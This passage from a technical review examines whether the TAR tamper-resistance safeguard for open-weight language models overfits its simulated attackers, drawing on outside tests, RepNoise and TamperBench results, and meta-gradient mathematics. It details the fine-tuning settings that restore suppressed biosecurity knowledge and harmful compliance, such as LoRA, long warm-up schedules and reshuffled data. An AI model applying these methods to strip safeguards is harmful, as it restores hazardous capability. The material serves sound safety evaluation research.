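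These 16 attacks aren't independent samples. The 40-step attack contains the entire 36-step attack, and all 16 share the same data order, optimiser and learning rate. The program also measures every loss on the same held-out batch, which makes the gradient less noisy but gives the results one more thing in common. For $n$ equally correlated samples with correlation $\rho$, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average is

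$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation were 0.9, the 16 points would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report the correlation, so 0.9 is only an illustration. The points give the defender information about different stages of an attack, but not about how a different optimiser or dataset would behave. Variety in optimisers and datasets has to come from the 750 separate runs and their settings.

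The trick also makes the typical simulated attack shorter than 64 steps. With a measurement after every fourth step, the average length is 34.

Even so, building the safeguard takes far more training than attacking it. The 750 runs total 48,000 simulated steps, 96 times as many as in a 500-step test attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. To fit the model into that memory, they added up the gradients point by point instead of storing every computation at once. They also moved the outer loop's optimiser to ordinary memory while the simulated attack ran.

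### Six training attackers and 26 test attackers

The biosecurity safeguard has six training attackers, which combine three data setups with two learning rates:

| Data used by the training attacker | Learning rates | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology passages from the Pile, a large collection of text | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 |
| Biology text from a dataset called Camel | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 |
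| Retain-set text, then the Pile biology passages | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 |

All six simulated attacks train the full set of weights for 64 steps, using AdamW with a batch size of 64 and no warm-up. In the two-part setup, the switch comes at a random point in each run, on average about two thirds of the way through. Tamirisa and colleagues added this setup after attacks that mixed the two kinds of text broke earlier versions of TAR.

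The training attackers therefore vary only in their data and learning rate. They all use the same optimiser, schedule and batch size, and update the same set of weights, so the outer loop does not optimise for resistance to attackers that change these settings.

The 26 test attackers each run for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attackers. The table groups the attackers in Tamirisa and colleagues' list by their other differences from the simulated ones.

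| Difference from the training attackers | Data | Test attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pile biology | 2 |
| Optimiser | Pile biology | 6 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Pile biology | 4 |
| Batch size of 32 or 128 | Pile biology | 4 |
| Learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ (once with warm-up) | Pile biology | 2 |
| LoRA in place of full-parameter training | Pile biology | 2 |
| No forget-set text at all | Retain set | 2 |
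| Forget-set text from a source not used in training | WMDP biosecurity texts | 2 |
| Forget-set text before retain-set text | Pile biology and retain set | 2 |

Twenty of the 26 train only on the same Pile biology passages as the training attackers. Sixteen of these also use the training attackers' learning rates and train all the weights. The passages make up only 7,558 samples, so an attacker that trains on 500 batches of 64 goes through them more than four times.

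The two LoRA attackers and the two with new biosecurity texts test generalisation most directly, because they differ from the training attackers in which weights they update or what text they train on. The two that use only retain-set text are also unfamiliar, because the biosecurity training attackers all eventually train on forget-set text. The last pair in the table reverses the order that the two-part training attackers used. For chemical security and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues included training attackers that use only retain-set text and had no new forget-set text of comparable quality for testing, which left 24 test attackers.

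The six attackers with other optimisers also look unfamiliar, but four of them may be too weak to be informative. These four use Adadelta or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rates that suit AdamW. At a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, AdamW changes each of eight billion weights by up to about that amount per step, so the whole step has a length of roughly $2 \times 10^{-5} \times \sqrt{8 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8$. SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so without momentum, a gradient of length 1 gives a step of length only $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Adadelta also normally uses a far higher rate. The remaining two attackers use a variant of AdamW, for which these rates are more reasonable.

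### Results on hazardous knowledge

Average biosecurity accuracy after an attack, across the 26 test attackers, was 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% with no safeguard. The next table adds the versions of TAR that Tamirisa and colleagues trained with parts of the method removed or changed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Retain accuracy before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
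|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Maximum entropy, no simulated attacks | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR without Random Mapping | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR with $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR ($\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The simulated attacks account for most of the resistance. Random Mapping alone lowered the score almost to chance, but the test attackers then restored 34 of the 43 points it removed. They restored 7 of 42 with the full method. Maximising entropy only at the released weights didn't help either, so the choice of loss alone can't explain the resistance.

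Random Mapping is needed to suppress biosecurity knowledge before an attack. Without it, the model scored 47.3% before any attack and 35.5% afterwards, so someone who wanted biosecurity answers would get better ones from the unmodified model. This is probably because the tamper-resistance loss applies only after an attack has begun and does little to suppress knowledge at the released weights.

TAR also did better than RMU on the other two subjects, though there was less knowledge to protect. In chemical security, post-attack accuracy was 27.1% for TAR and 46.0% for RMU. In cybersecurity, it was 28.6% for TAR and 42.2% for RMU.

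These averages show little about the worst attack. The mean over 26 attackers could be 35.2% even if five of them had restored the original 70.5%, as long as the others stayed close to chance. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. Each attacker's score is itself an average of three runs with different data orders, so a single successful run may not be apparent from it. In the first release, an error made the test orders repeat some of the training orders. Qi and colleagues warn that evaluations of such defences can easily make them look more durable than they are.

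Weak attackers could also pull down the average for every safeguard. RMU's 64.9% is close to the 64.5% that would result if four of the 26 attackers had restored nothing and the other 22 had restored everything. Other combinations would give the same figure, but Tamirisa and colleagues say that safeguards other than TAR withstood a small number of the attacks.

### The cost in general ability

TAR lowered retain accuracy in the biosecurity experiment from 67.3% to 54.7%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about 30% of its above-chance accuracy on general knowledge. The drop was 11.7 points for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity. Both stages of TAR contribute to the loss. In biosecurity, Random Mapping alone lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, and simulated attacks without Random Mapping lowered it by 4.8. Together, these nearly equal the full drop of 12.6 points.

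The developer can reduce the drop in retain accuracy by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ instead of 4, retain accuracy was 7.8 points higher and post-attack accuracy only 4.7 points higher. The lower weight therefore kept most of the measured resistance with less than half the drop in retain accuracy.

Ordinary users can still fine-tune the protected model for other purposes, at least at a low learning rate. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity version on economics texts with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical security version gained 4.2 points in economics, and its chemical security score fell slightly.

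Fine-tuning on the suppressed subject has a much broader effect. When an attack failed to restore the forbidden knowledge, retain accuracy was also low afterwards. In preliminary experiments, it stayed high with many of the other safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because an attacker who wants a working model has to preserve its general ability. But a low biosecurity score after an attack can therefore come from general damage to the model rather than selective loss of the subject. Harmless users could also ruin their own model if their data happened to contain forget-set material.

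### The weaker result for refusal

The refusal version used three training attackers, each running for 64 steps on harmful answers from one dialogue dataset, with learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The outer loop ran for 100 rounds. Tamirisa and colleagues then trained the model for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to restore some of its conversational ability.

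All five test attackers used a different dataset of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They made ten passes through the data at a batch size of 32, which took about 170 steps, so most of these attacks were much shorter than those on the biosecurity model. After the attacks, adversarial prompts drew harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before fine-tuning, the TAR model had given harmful answers more often than the ordinary model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. The TAR model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, was 6.3 out of 10, down from 8.1.

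This fits the pattern expected from overfitting better than the biosecurity averages do. By the end of training, the attacked copies favoured the refusal in nearly every held-out pair throughout the simulated attack, so by the measure it optimised, the safeguard had learned to stop its training attackers. Attackers with new data then largely succeeded. However, the two results use different measures. A model can favour a refusal over one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer when given an adversarial prompt, as the 31.4% before any attack indicates.

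Hossain and colleagues found a larger loss of ability when they tested a TAR model released by its developers. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question, the model scored about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the model without the defence. Formatting caused part of the difference, since 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't include an answer letter. When another language model graded the content of the responses instead, the score rose to only 24%.

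The same model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. That score also depends on how specific and convincing the answers are, so some of the improvement may reflect a less capable model. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves with its default settings, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not fall on the other two models they tried.

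## Results against attackers that were not simulated

Most of the results for TAR so far come from its developers, who chose both the training attackers and the test attackers. Qi and colleagues repeated some of the developers' attacks under slightly different conditions. They attacked the retrained biosecurity model that the developers had released, so errors in reimplementing the defence can't explain their results. In their tests, this model scored 28.1% on the WMDP biosecurity questions before any attack, compared with 71.1% for the same Llama model without a safeguard.

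They ran six kinds of attack at a learning rate that TAR had simulated, but for 1,000 steps each instead of the 64 in the simulated attacks. Four copied attacks from the first release of the TAR paper, and two were new. The table lists their other differences from the training attackers and the scores on the biosecurity questions after each attack.

| Difference from the training attackers, apart from length | First release of the TAR paper | Qi and colleagues |
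|---|---|---|
| None | About 45% | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Batch size of 32 instead of 64 | No recovery | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Warm-up over 30 steps | No recovery | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
| LoRA | Accuracy largely restored | Accuracy largely restored |
| Warm-up over 100 steps, then a falling learning rate | Not tested | Accuracy largely restored, with little variation |
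| The same schedule, with retain-set text only | Not tested | Accuracy largely restored |

### The order of the examples

Training programs usually shuffle their examples using a seed, a number that determines the random order. TAR's code set its own seeds, but a Hugging Face component that divides the data among processors replaced them with a default. Tamirisa and colleagues found this fault after the first release. It meant that every order in their tests had already occurred during training. Qi and colleagues add that the same software could also leave the examples unshuffled, in their stored order.

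The overlap could matter because the simulated attacks were short. The attacker's share of the Pile biology passages is 6,046 samples, so one pass through them in batches of 64 takes about 95 steps, while a simulated attack stops after 64 steps. If a test attack used the same data order and batch size, its first 64 batches would be identical to those of an attack that the outer loop had already trained the model to resist.

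After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. In all five runs the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps, and then the runs diverged. In the first release they had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but in the revised paper they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and use 500 in their tests.

Reshuffling the examples is close to a fair test of overfitting, because it doesn't make an attack stronger on average. But the earlier results may have been more stable because the attack was repeated in one fixed order. That is nearly the same as running it once, so the results could have varied little whether or not the model had adapted to that order. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how often attacks succeed over many runs with orders from training and many with new orders, and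 neither group reports that comparison.

Qi and colleagues worked around the fault by shuffling the data before the program loaded it, then ran three of the original attacks five times each with different seeds. For all three, the best run scored above 60%, which closes at least 74% of the gap between the protected model's score and the unprotected model's. The figures in the first TAR paper fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine results, but each came from a single run and scores varied widely between runs.

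One of the three attacks succeeded in at least one run even though it used the same data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size as a training attacker. That leaves the order of the examples and the length of the attack as the possible explanations.

Tamirisa and colleagues reply that resistance to nearly all their test attackers stays consistent across different data orders for up to 500 steps. Their published average of 35.2% comes from attacks of that length, with three data orders for each attacker. This reply is compatible with the outside results, since Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for twice as long.

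A limit of 500 steps mostly protects against attackers who give up early. Going from 500 steps to 1,000 only doubles the attacker's compute, and 1,000 steps are about 2% of the 48,000 that the developer simulates to build the safeguard. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers of defences like TAR often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best of them at several hundred.

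### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluator runs one attack five times. Four runs leave the model at 25%, which is chance, and one restores it to 62%. The average is

$$\frac{4 \times 25 + 62}{5} = 32.4\%.$$

This is slightly better than TAR's published average, although one run in five has broken the safeguard. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

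$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.2$, five tries give $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$, and 14 tries give about 96%.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a model is resistant. By the same formula, an attack that succeeds one time in five has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, so an evaluator who tries it only three times would miss it about half the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and five failures with one as high as 45%. To rule out a success rate above 5%, the evaluator would need 59 failures and no successes. That many runs would take a lot of compute for an eight-billion-parameter model, and they would test only one combination of settings.

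Successes are more informative than failures. Qi and colleagues ran each of three attacks five times, and each attack succeeded at least once. If every run had a 10% chance of success, this would happen only about 7% of the time; at 20%, it would happen about 30% of the time. The true rates probably differ between the attacks, but rates far below 10% would make this result unlikely.

Qi and colleagues argue that evaluators who average results over different attackers should at least account for clusters of near-identical attacks, and that the worst case matters more than the average for a security claim.

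### The learning-rate schedule

One of the new attacks changed only the learning rate schedule of an original attack and succeeded much more reliably. The original raised the learning rate over 30 steps and then held it constant, but its results varied a lot and some runs failed. The new version raised the rate over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it, which consistently restored most of the biosecurity accuracy.

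Qi and colleagues estimate that both versions of the attack need about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, so the new schedule requires no extra compute. It could still be a stronger attack in general, even against safeguards trained without simulated attackers, because a long warm-up followed by a falling learning rate tends to steady training on any model. Running both schedules on a model with ordinary unlearning would test this, but their comparison covers only TAR.

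They also designed this attack with TAR in mind, after noticing that the loss jumped in the first steps of their failed runs. The attack is therefore a reasonable guide to what a careful attacker could achieve, since anyone with the weights can watch the loss during training and adjust, but a poor guide to what a careless one would.

The TAR paper came fairly close to testing the combination that mattered, a warm-up with a falling learning rate. Its list of 26 biosecurity attackers could easily be mistaken for good coverage of schedules, since three used a 30-step warm-up and two used a schedule that repeatedly lowers the learning rate and resets it. But none combined a warm-up with a falling rate.

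### The training software

Qi and colleagues also ran the same attacks in both the code published with the TAR paper and a widely used fine-tuning program from Hugging Face. The settings were nominally identical, but the attacks were generally more stable and more successful in the Hugging Face program.

A list of settings doesn't fully describe an attack. Two programs can use the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps and still produce different models, because they handle unlisted details differently. Developers who train against simulated attackers are therefore training against one program's implementation of those attacks.

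The Hugging Face program may be better at fine-tuning because many people have used and corrected it over several years. That would be a simpler explanation for this result than overfitting to TAR's own software, and Qi and colleagues take roughly this view. They recommend that evaluators use well-tested attack programs, because a flawed one makes any safeguard look stronger than it is.

### LoRA and low learning rates

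Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported in their analysis that TAR was weak against LoRA, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it. Apart from using LoRA, Qi and colleagues' attack had the same settings as the attack closest to the training attackers. It largely restored the model's accuracy and, by their estimate, needed about 20% less computation.

Results from TamperBench suggest that LoRA is not simply a stronger attack than full fine-tuning. Across the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the most harmful LoRA attack on each model averaged 0.81 on their harmfulness scale, and the most harmful full fine-tuning attack averaged 0.82. The comparison is indirect, because those scores measure compliance with harmful requests, not biosecurity knowledge. Still, if the two methods are about equally strong in general and LoRA does much better against TAR, then the difference has something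 to do with TAR, which was trained only against attackers that updated all the weights.

The other weakness the developers reported was to learning rates outside the simulated range. Only two of their biosecurity attackers used such a rate, and both used a tenth of the lowest simulated rate. Stronger attacks are unlikely to explain this weakness, because these two attackers took much smaller steps than the rest.

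Tamirisa and colleagues describe both results as a sign that TAR is sensitive to the attackers it samples during training, which amounts to overfitting. This is the best-supported case of overfitting in the evidence on TAR, but it is not certain. LoRA and small steps both limit how far the model can move at the start of an attack. If TAR works by making large early changes destructive, these attacks would get around it no matter how many LoRA attackers the developer had simulated.

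### Training on retain data

The last of the six attacks kept the schedule with the long warm-up but trained only on the retain set. It largely restored biosecurity accuracy in both programs.

Qi and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the model had ever lost the knowledge. They argue that training on text without the suppressed information shouldn't be able to bring that information back. But the retain set is closer to the subject than this suggests. To build it, Tamirisa and colleagues filtered the Pile for text on biology and had a language model sort the passages into cellular biology and everything else. The 7,558 passages on cellular biology became the forget set. The other 42,426, which still contain a lot of biology, became the part of the retain set that this attack used.

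With some settings and seeds, attacks using biology text also restored the model's scores in chemical security and cybersecurity. This is harder to explain as the model learning from the attack text, because biology passages can't have taught it much about computer security.

It is difficult to tell whether this result shows overfitting. The biosecurity model's training did not simulate retain-only attacks, but Tamirisa and colleagues included two in their tests, and they report that TAR kept accuracy close to chance under nearly all of their test attacks. The later attack was twice as long as those two and used a different schedule, so it may have succeeded for reasons other than its data. It also required the most computation of the six, an estimated 2.8 times or so as much as the matching attack on forget-set text.

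### Whether the test attackers were strong enough

If some of the 26 test attackers were too weak to restore anything, TAR's average looks better than it should. Models with ordinary unlearning can help check this, but a model without a safeguard can't, because it has no lost accuracy to recover. The average for RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, is about what we would expect if four of the 26 attackers were too weak.

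The same estimate is higher for LLMU, another unlearning method, for which Tamirisa and colleagues measured a biosecurity score of 29.9% before the attacks and 61.3% afterwards. If weak attackers restored nothing and all the others brought the model back to the unprotected 70.5%, the number of weak attackers is

$$26 \times \frac{70.5 - 61.3}{70.5 - 29.9} \approx 5.9 .$$

This is close to an upper limit, because attackers who restored part of the accuracy would also lower the average. The lower RMU figure fits well with the four attackers whose optimisers were badly matched to their learning rates.

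If six of the attackers were useless and left TAR at its original 28.1%, the other 20 would have averaged 37.3%, compared with 35.2% for all 26. So weak attackers account for only about two points of TAR's result, and TAR keeps its advantage over ordinary unlearning. Most attacks that undo RMU within 500 steps fail to undo TAR in the same number of steps. The outside tests are consistent with this, but they show that the resistance is less reliable than the average suggests, often fails by 1,000 steps, and depends on how the attacker trains.

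### RepNoise, a safeguard without simulated attackers

Reshuffled data and different software also broke RepNoise (Representation Noising), a safeguard whose training has no inner loop of simulated attackers to overfit to. Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise to make harmful behaviour hard to restore. It trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise, while keeping its performance on ordinary text.

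RepNoise's developers reported that their protected version of Llama 2 still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented those examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most probable next token, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues only turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as the unprotected model after the same attack.

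Changing the software had an even larger effect. Attacks run with Hugging Face's software consistently made the protected model as harmful as the unprotected one. This was at least partly because the original attack code mistakenly trained the model to predict the questions and the empty padding after each text, as well as the answers. The mistake made the original attack weaker than intended.

Fine-tuning a RepNoise-protected model on only 100 examples, none with a harmful question, also largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test questions in the original evaluation also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. When they built new sets with no overlap, they found no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models after an attack.

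New data orders, new software and unrelated data all weakened a defence trained without simulated attackers, and similar changes weakened TAR. This fragility is therefore not enough to show that TAR overfitted to its training attackers. It may be common to safeguards that try to make a model hard to fine-tune, whatever method they use.

RepNoise isn't a perfect control. It protects refusal, whereas TAR protects the absence of knowledge, and it was applied to an older and slightly smaller model. Given the faulty attack code, it may also have had little real resistance to lose, while TAR clearly did better than ordinary unlearning under the same attacks. A better control would be a version of TAR with the same model, data and losses but no inner loop. Tamirisa and colleagues trained something similar when they tested Random Mapping alone, and their 500-step attacks largely broke it. This shows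 that the simulated attacks produced the resistance, but not whether the resistance is specific to those attacks.

### Searching for the strongest attack

More recent work has moved away from fixed lists of attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that even defences built to withstand tampering "can be easily undone", and cite the work by Qi and colleagues as showing the same. Their conclusion is about tamper-resistant defences as a group, so it adds to the general case against them but doesn't help decide whether TAR in particular overfitted.

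TamperBench provides the most useful evidence on TAR because it adapts the attack to each model. For each combination of a model and one of nine attacks, Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 sets of attack settings and kept the most harmful result. This approximates an attacker who tries different settings. The test is fair to the defences in one respect, because unprotected models go through the same search and provide a baseline.

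The search also had to stay within TamperBench's 10% limit on lost general knowledge. Qi and colleagues set no such limit and reported only WMDP scores after their attacks, so it is unclear how capable the restored models were. The TAR model they started from was already badly damaged. It solved 4.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. An attacker might restore the model's ability to answer biosecurity questions without making it capable enough to do much with that knowledge.

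The limit in TamperBench only partly deals with this, because it is relative to each model's own starting score. The released TAR model started so far below ordinary Llama on MMLU-Pro that an attacked version could meet the limit and still be much less capable than an attacked version of ordinary Llama.

Hossain and colleagues tested three versions of TAR, only one of which was the developers' own model. They measured harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1 in all three tests.

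| Version of TAR | Attack | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model released by TAR's developers | Worst of nine attacks | About 0.76, compared with 0.88 without a defence |
| Reimplementation in TamperBench, default settings | Average of the malicious attacks | 0.79, compared with 0.85, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no improvement on two other models |
| TAR-V, an implementation from the code of another defence | Full-strength LoRA | At least 0.82 on all three models |

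The developers' own model did best, but it was also the least capable to begin with. The other two versions may have failed because the reimplementation was flawed or the default settings didn't suit the model. Their failure is still some evidence that TAR's results don't transfer easily to other models.

Other defences did no better. Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven in total and applied each to three models. Four of the seven stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected baseline on two of those models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two more, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and malicious attacks still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70. CRL, one of the four that made almost no difference, separates harmful and harmless representations inside the model. Like RepNoise, it does not rehearse fine-tuning attacks, so failure is not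 limited to defences that do.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. They searched for the strongest attack within those limits on each unprotected model, tuned the defence against it, and then searched for new attacks on the defended model. The second search matters because a defence that had only learned to stop one set of attack settings would have failed when the search found another.

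The tuning helped under these conditions. For TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmfulness after the weak attack fell from 0.39 to 0.22. For Booster, another defence, it fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. Against full-strength LoRA, the tuned defences failed like the untuned ones, with harmfulness of 0.82 or more in every case.

TAR-V also partly resisted attacks with settings that the developer hadn't tuned against, as long as the attacks were short and used mostly harmless data. The full-strength attack was longer, contained more harmful data and could use a wider range of settings, so it may have succeeded more because it was stronger than because its settings were new to the defense.

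## Short simulated attacks and approximate gradients

TAR simplifies its simulated attacks in two ways that limit what the defender can learn from them. The simulated attacks last 64 steps, while the test attacks last 500 or 1,000. TAR's outer loop also updates the released weights using a first-order approximation, which ignores how the update would change the attack itself. SOPHON uses the same approximation. MLAC differentiates through its simulated attacks, but Henderson and colleagues applied it to a very small model and to attacks of at most 16 steps.

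### Differentiating through a two-step attack

Take an attack of two plain gradient steps:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_1).$$

The defender wants to know how the tamper-resistance loss at the end, $L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_2)$, depends on the released weights $\theta_0$. Suppose the defender moves $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\delta$. The attacker's first gradient then changes by $C_0\delta$, where $C_0$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at $\theta_0$, which describes its curvature there. So $\theta_1$ moves by $(I - \alpha C_0)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second step does the same with the curvature at $\theta_1$, and $\theta_2$ moves by $(I - \alpha C_1)(I - \alpha C_0)\delta$. Writing $g = \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_2)$ for the gradient at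 the attacked weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_2) = (I - \alpha C_0)(I - \alpha C_1)\,g = \underbrace{g}_{\text{kept}} \;\underbrace{-\,\alpha C_0\, g - \alpha C_1\, g + \alpha^2 C_0 C_1\, g}_{\text{dropped}} .$$

The exact meta-gradient multiplies $g$, the loss gradient at the attacked weights, by one Jacobian for each attack step. The first-order approximation replaces every Jacobian with the identity, all 64 of them in a 64-step attack, and keeps only $g$. The approximation works the same way when the attacker uses AdamW, which also rescales the attacker's gradients.

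*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) describes the first-order approximation as treating the inner-loop gradients as constants. This makes the attacked weights equal to the released weights plus a fixed displacement, so the defender learns to make the model worse for the attacker at the weights the attack reached, but not to redirect the attack.

The loss can be split to show this. For a small learning rate and an attack of $K$ steps,

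$$L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) \approx L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_0) - \alpha K\, g_{\text{TR}} \cdot g_{\text{attack}},$$

where $g_{\text{TR}}$ and $g_{\text{attack}}$ are the gradients of the two losses at the released weights. The defender gains if the two gradients point in similar directions, because the attacker's own steps then lower the defender's loss. The gradient of their product has two parts:

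$$\nabla\big(g_{\text{TR}} \cdot g_{\text{attack}}\big) = \underbrace{C_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{attack}}}_{\text{kept}} + \underbrace{C_{\text{attack}}\, g_{\text{TR}}}_{\text{dropped}} .$$

The approximate gradient drops the part that would change the attacker's gradient. In ordinary meta-learning, both losses come from the same task, and Nichol and colleagues show that the dropped and kept parts are then equal on average. The approximation therefore keeps half of the effect and points in the right direction. TAR uses entropy for the defender and cross-entropy for the attacker, so the part it drops may not resemble the part it keeps.

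The size of the error depends on curvature. In a direction with curvature $h$, each factor is $1 - \alpha h$. If $\alpha h = 0.05$, moving the released weights by one unit moves the end of a 64-step attack by only $0.95^{64} \approx 0.04$ units, because the attack undoes nearly all of the change. Under the first-order approximation, it would move by the full unit, about 27 times too much. In a flatter direction with $\alpha h = 0.001$, it actually moves by 0.94 units, so the approximation is good. The defender therefore can't tell which changes to the released weights would survive an attack.

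The approximation has worked well in the field it came from. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) found that it did almost as well as the full gradient on a standard image benchmark and sped up computation by about a third. They suggested that common neural networks are nearly linear over small distances, so second derivatives matter little. But that benchmark tests learning from a few examples in a few steps, and the factors that the approximation neglects multiply as attacks get longer. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the resulting bias as irreducible. Averaging over more simulated attacks makes the gradient less noisy but does not remove this bias.

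### Why raising cross-entropy protects only the first steps

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR for 750 rounds with each of two tamper-resistance losses and tracked how the simulated attacker performed at each step. Training to raise the attacker's cross-entropy, up to the cap of about 11.8, hindered the attacker only in the first few steps, while training to maximise entropy eventually hindered it at all 64.

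Raising only the early losses is enough to improve the average. Suppose the program measures an uncapped loss at four points. Losses of 41, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as four losses of 11.75, but in the first case the attacker ends up with a working model. The early losses are also the easiest to raise, because after one step the weights are still very close to the released weights, which the defender controls directly, and the first-order gradient is nearly exact.

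The cap makes this less rewarding. The average in the example falls to about 4.4, so the defender would do much better by raising the later losses too. But the outer loop can still raise the average from 2 to about 4.4 without making any progress against the rest of the attack, and in TAR's training it went little further than that.

It is less clear why entropy worked, since TAR averages it over the attack in the same way. One possible reason is that high cross-entropy is a weaker condition than high entropy. A model can have high cross-entropy because it confidently predicts wrong tokens while still holding information about the right ones, and a few training steps may be enough to recover it. The comparison concerns the simulated attacks, so it shows that entropy is a better loss for resisting the attackers used in training, but it doesn't show that the resistance generalises.

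### Varying the length of the simulated attack

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained TAR with simulated attacks (inner loops) of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. Each time, the attacker's loss plateaued before it fell. With longer simulated attacks, the plateau was higher and lasted longer.

The test attack was the same for all four models and only the training differed, so differences in attack strength can't explain the result. Longer simulations seem to produce longer resistance.

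However, other things may have changed along with the horizon. If all four versions had the same number of rounds, the 64-step version went through eight times as many simulated steps as the 8-step version. It may also have lost more general ability, and a badly damaged model could be slow to learn anything. Tamirisa and colleagues report only loss curves for this experiment, not retain accuracy or WMDP scores. They also describe the test attack inconsistently. They write that the attack used held-out forget-set text, but the attacker they cite by number trains on both forget-set and retain-set text.

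### The plateau beyond 64 steps

In a separate test of the 64-step model, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step biosecurity attack at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss at which the model regains biosecurity knowledge.

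A loss of 7 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-7}$, or about 1 in 1,100, for the correct next token, compared with 1 in 128,256 for a uniform guess. The attacked model therefore predicted much better than a uniform guess but was still far from useful. Entropy stayed close to its maximum only for about the first 200 steps, or three times the simulated horizon, so the attacker's loss stayed high even after the model had left the high-entropy state that TAR trains for.

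Resistance might outlast the simulation because every long attack begins with a short one. If the settings match, step 65 starts where a simulated attack would have ended, with a model whose predictions are close to uniform, and the attacker has to recover from there. This would also explain why attacks that begin differently, such as those with a long warm-up, do better.

Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR can generalise far beyond 64 steps. The evidence supports this up to 500 steps, but their five runs with different data orders diverged after that, so the flat 1,000-step curve shows that such a result is possible, not that it is typical. A long plateau may also be only a delay, as an attack on SOPHON with Adam made no progress for 50 times the simulated horizon and then recovered most of the task.

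### Short-horizon bias in earlier research

Meta-learning researchers found a related problem several years before TAR. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used simulated training runs to choose learning-rate schedules for neural networks. Schedules chosen on short runs did badly on long ones, a problem they called short-horizon bias. After 20,000 steps, a small network for recognising handwritten digits had a training loss more than 1,000 times as high with a schedule tuned on 100-step runs as with one tuned on 20,000-step runs.

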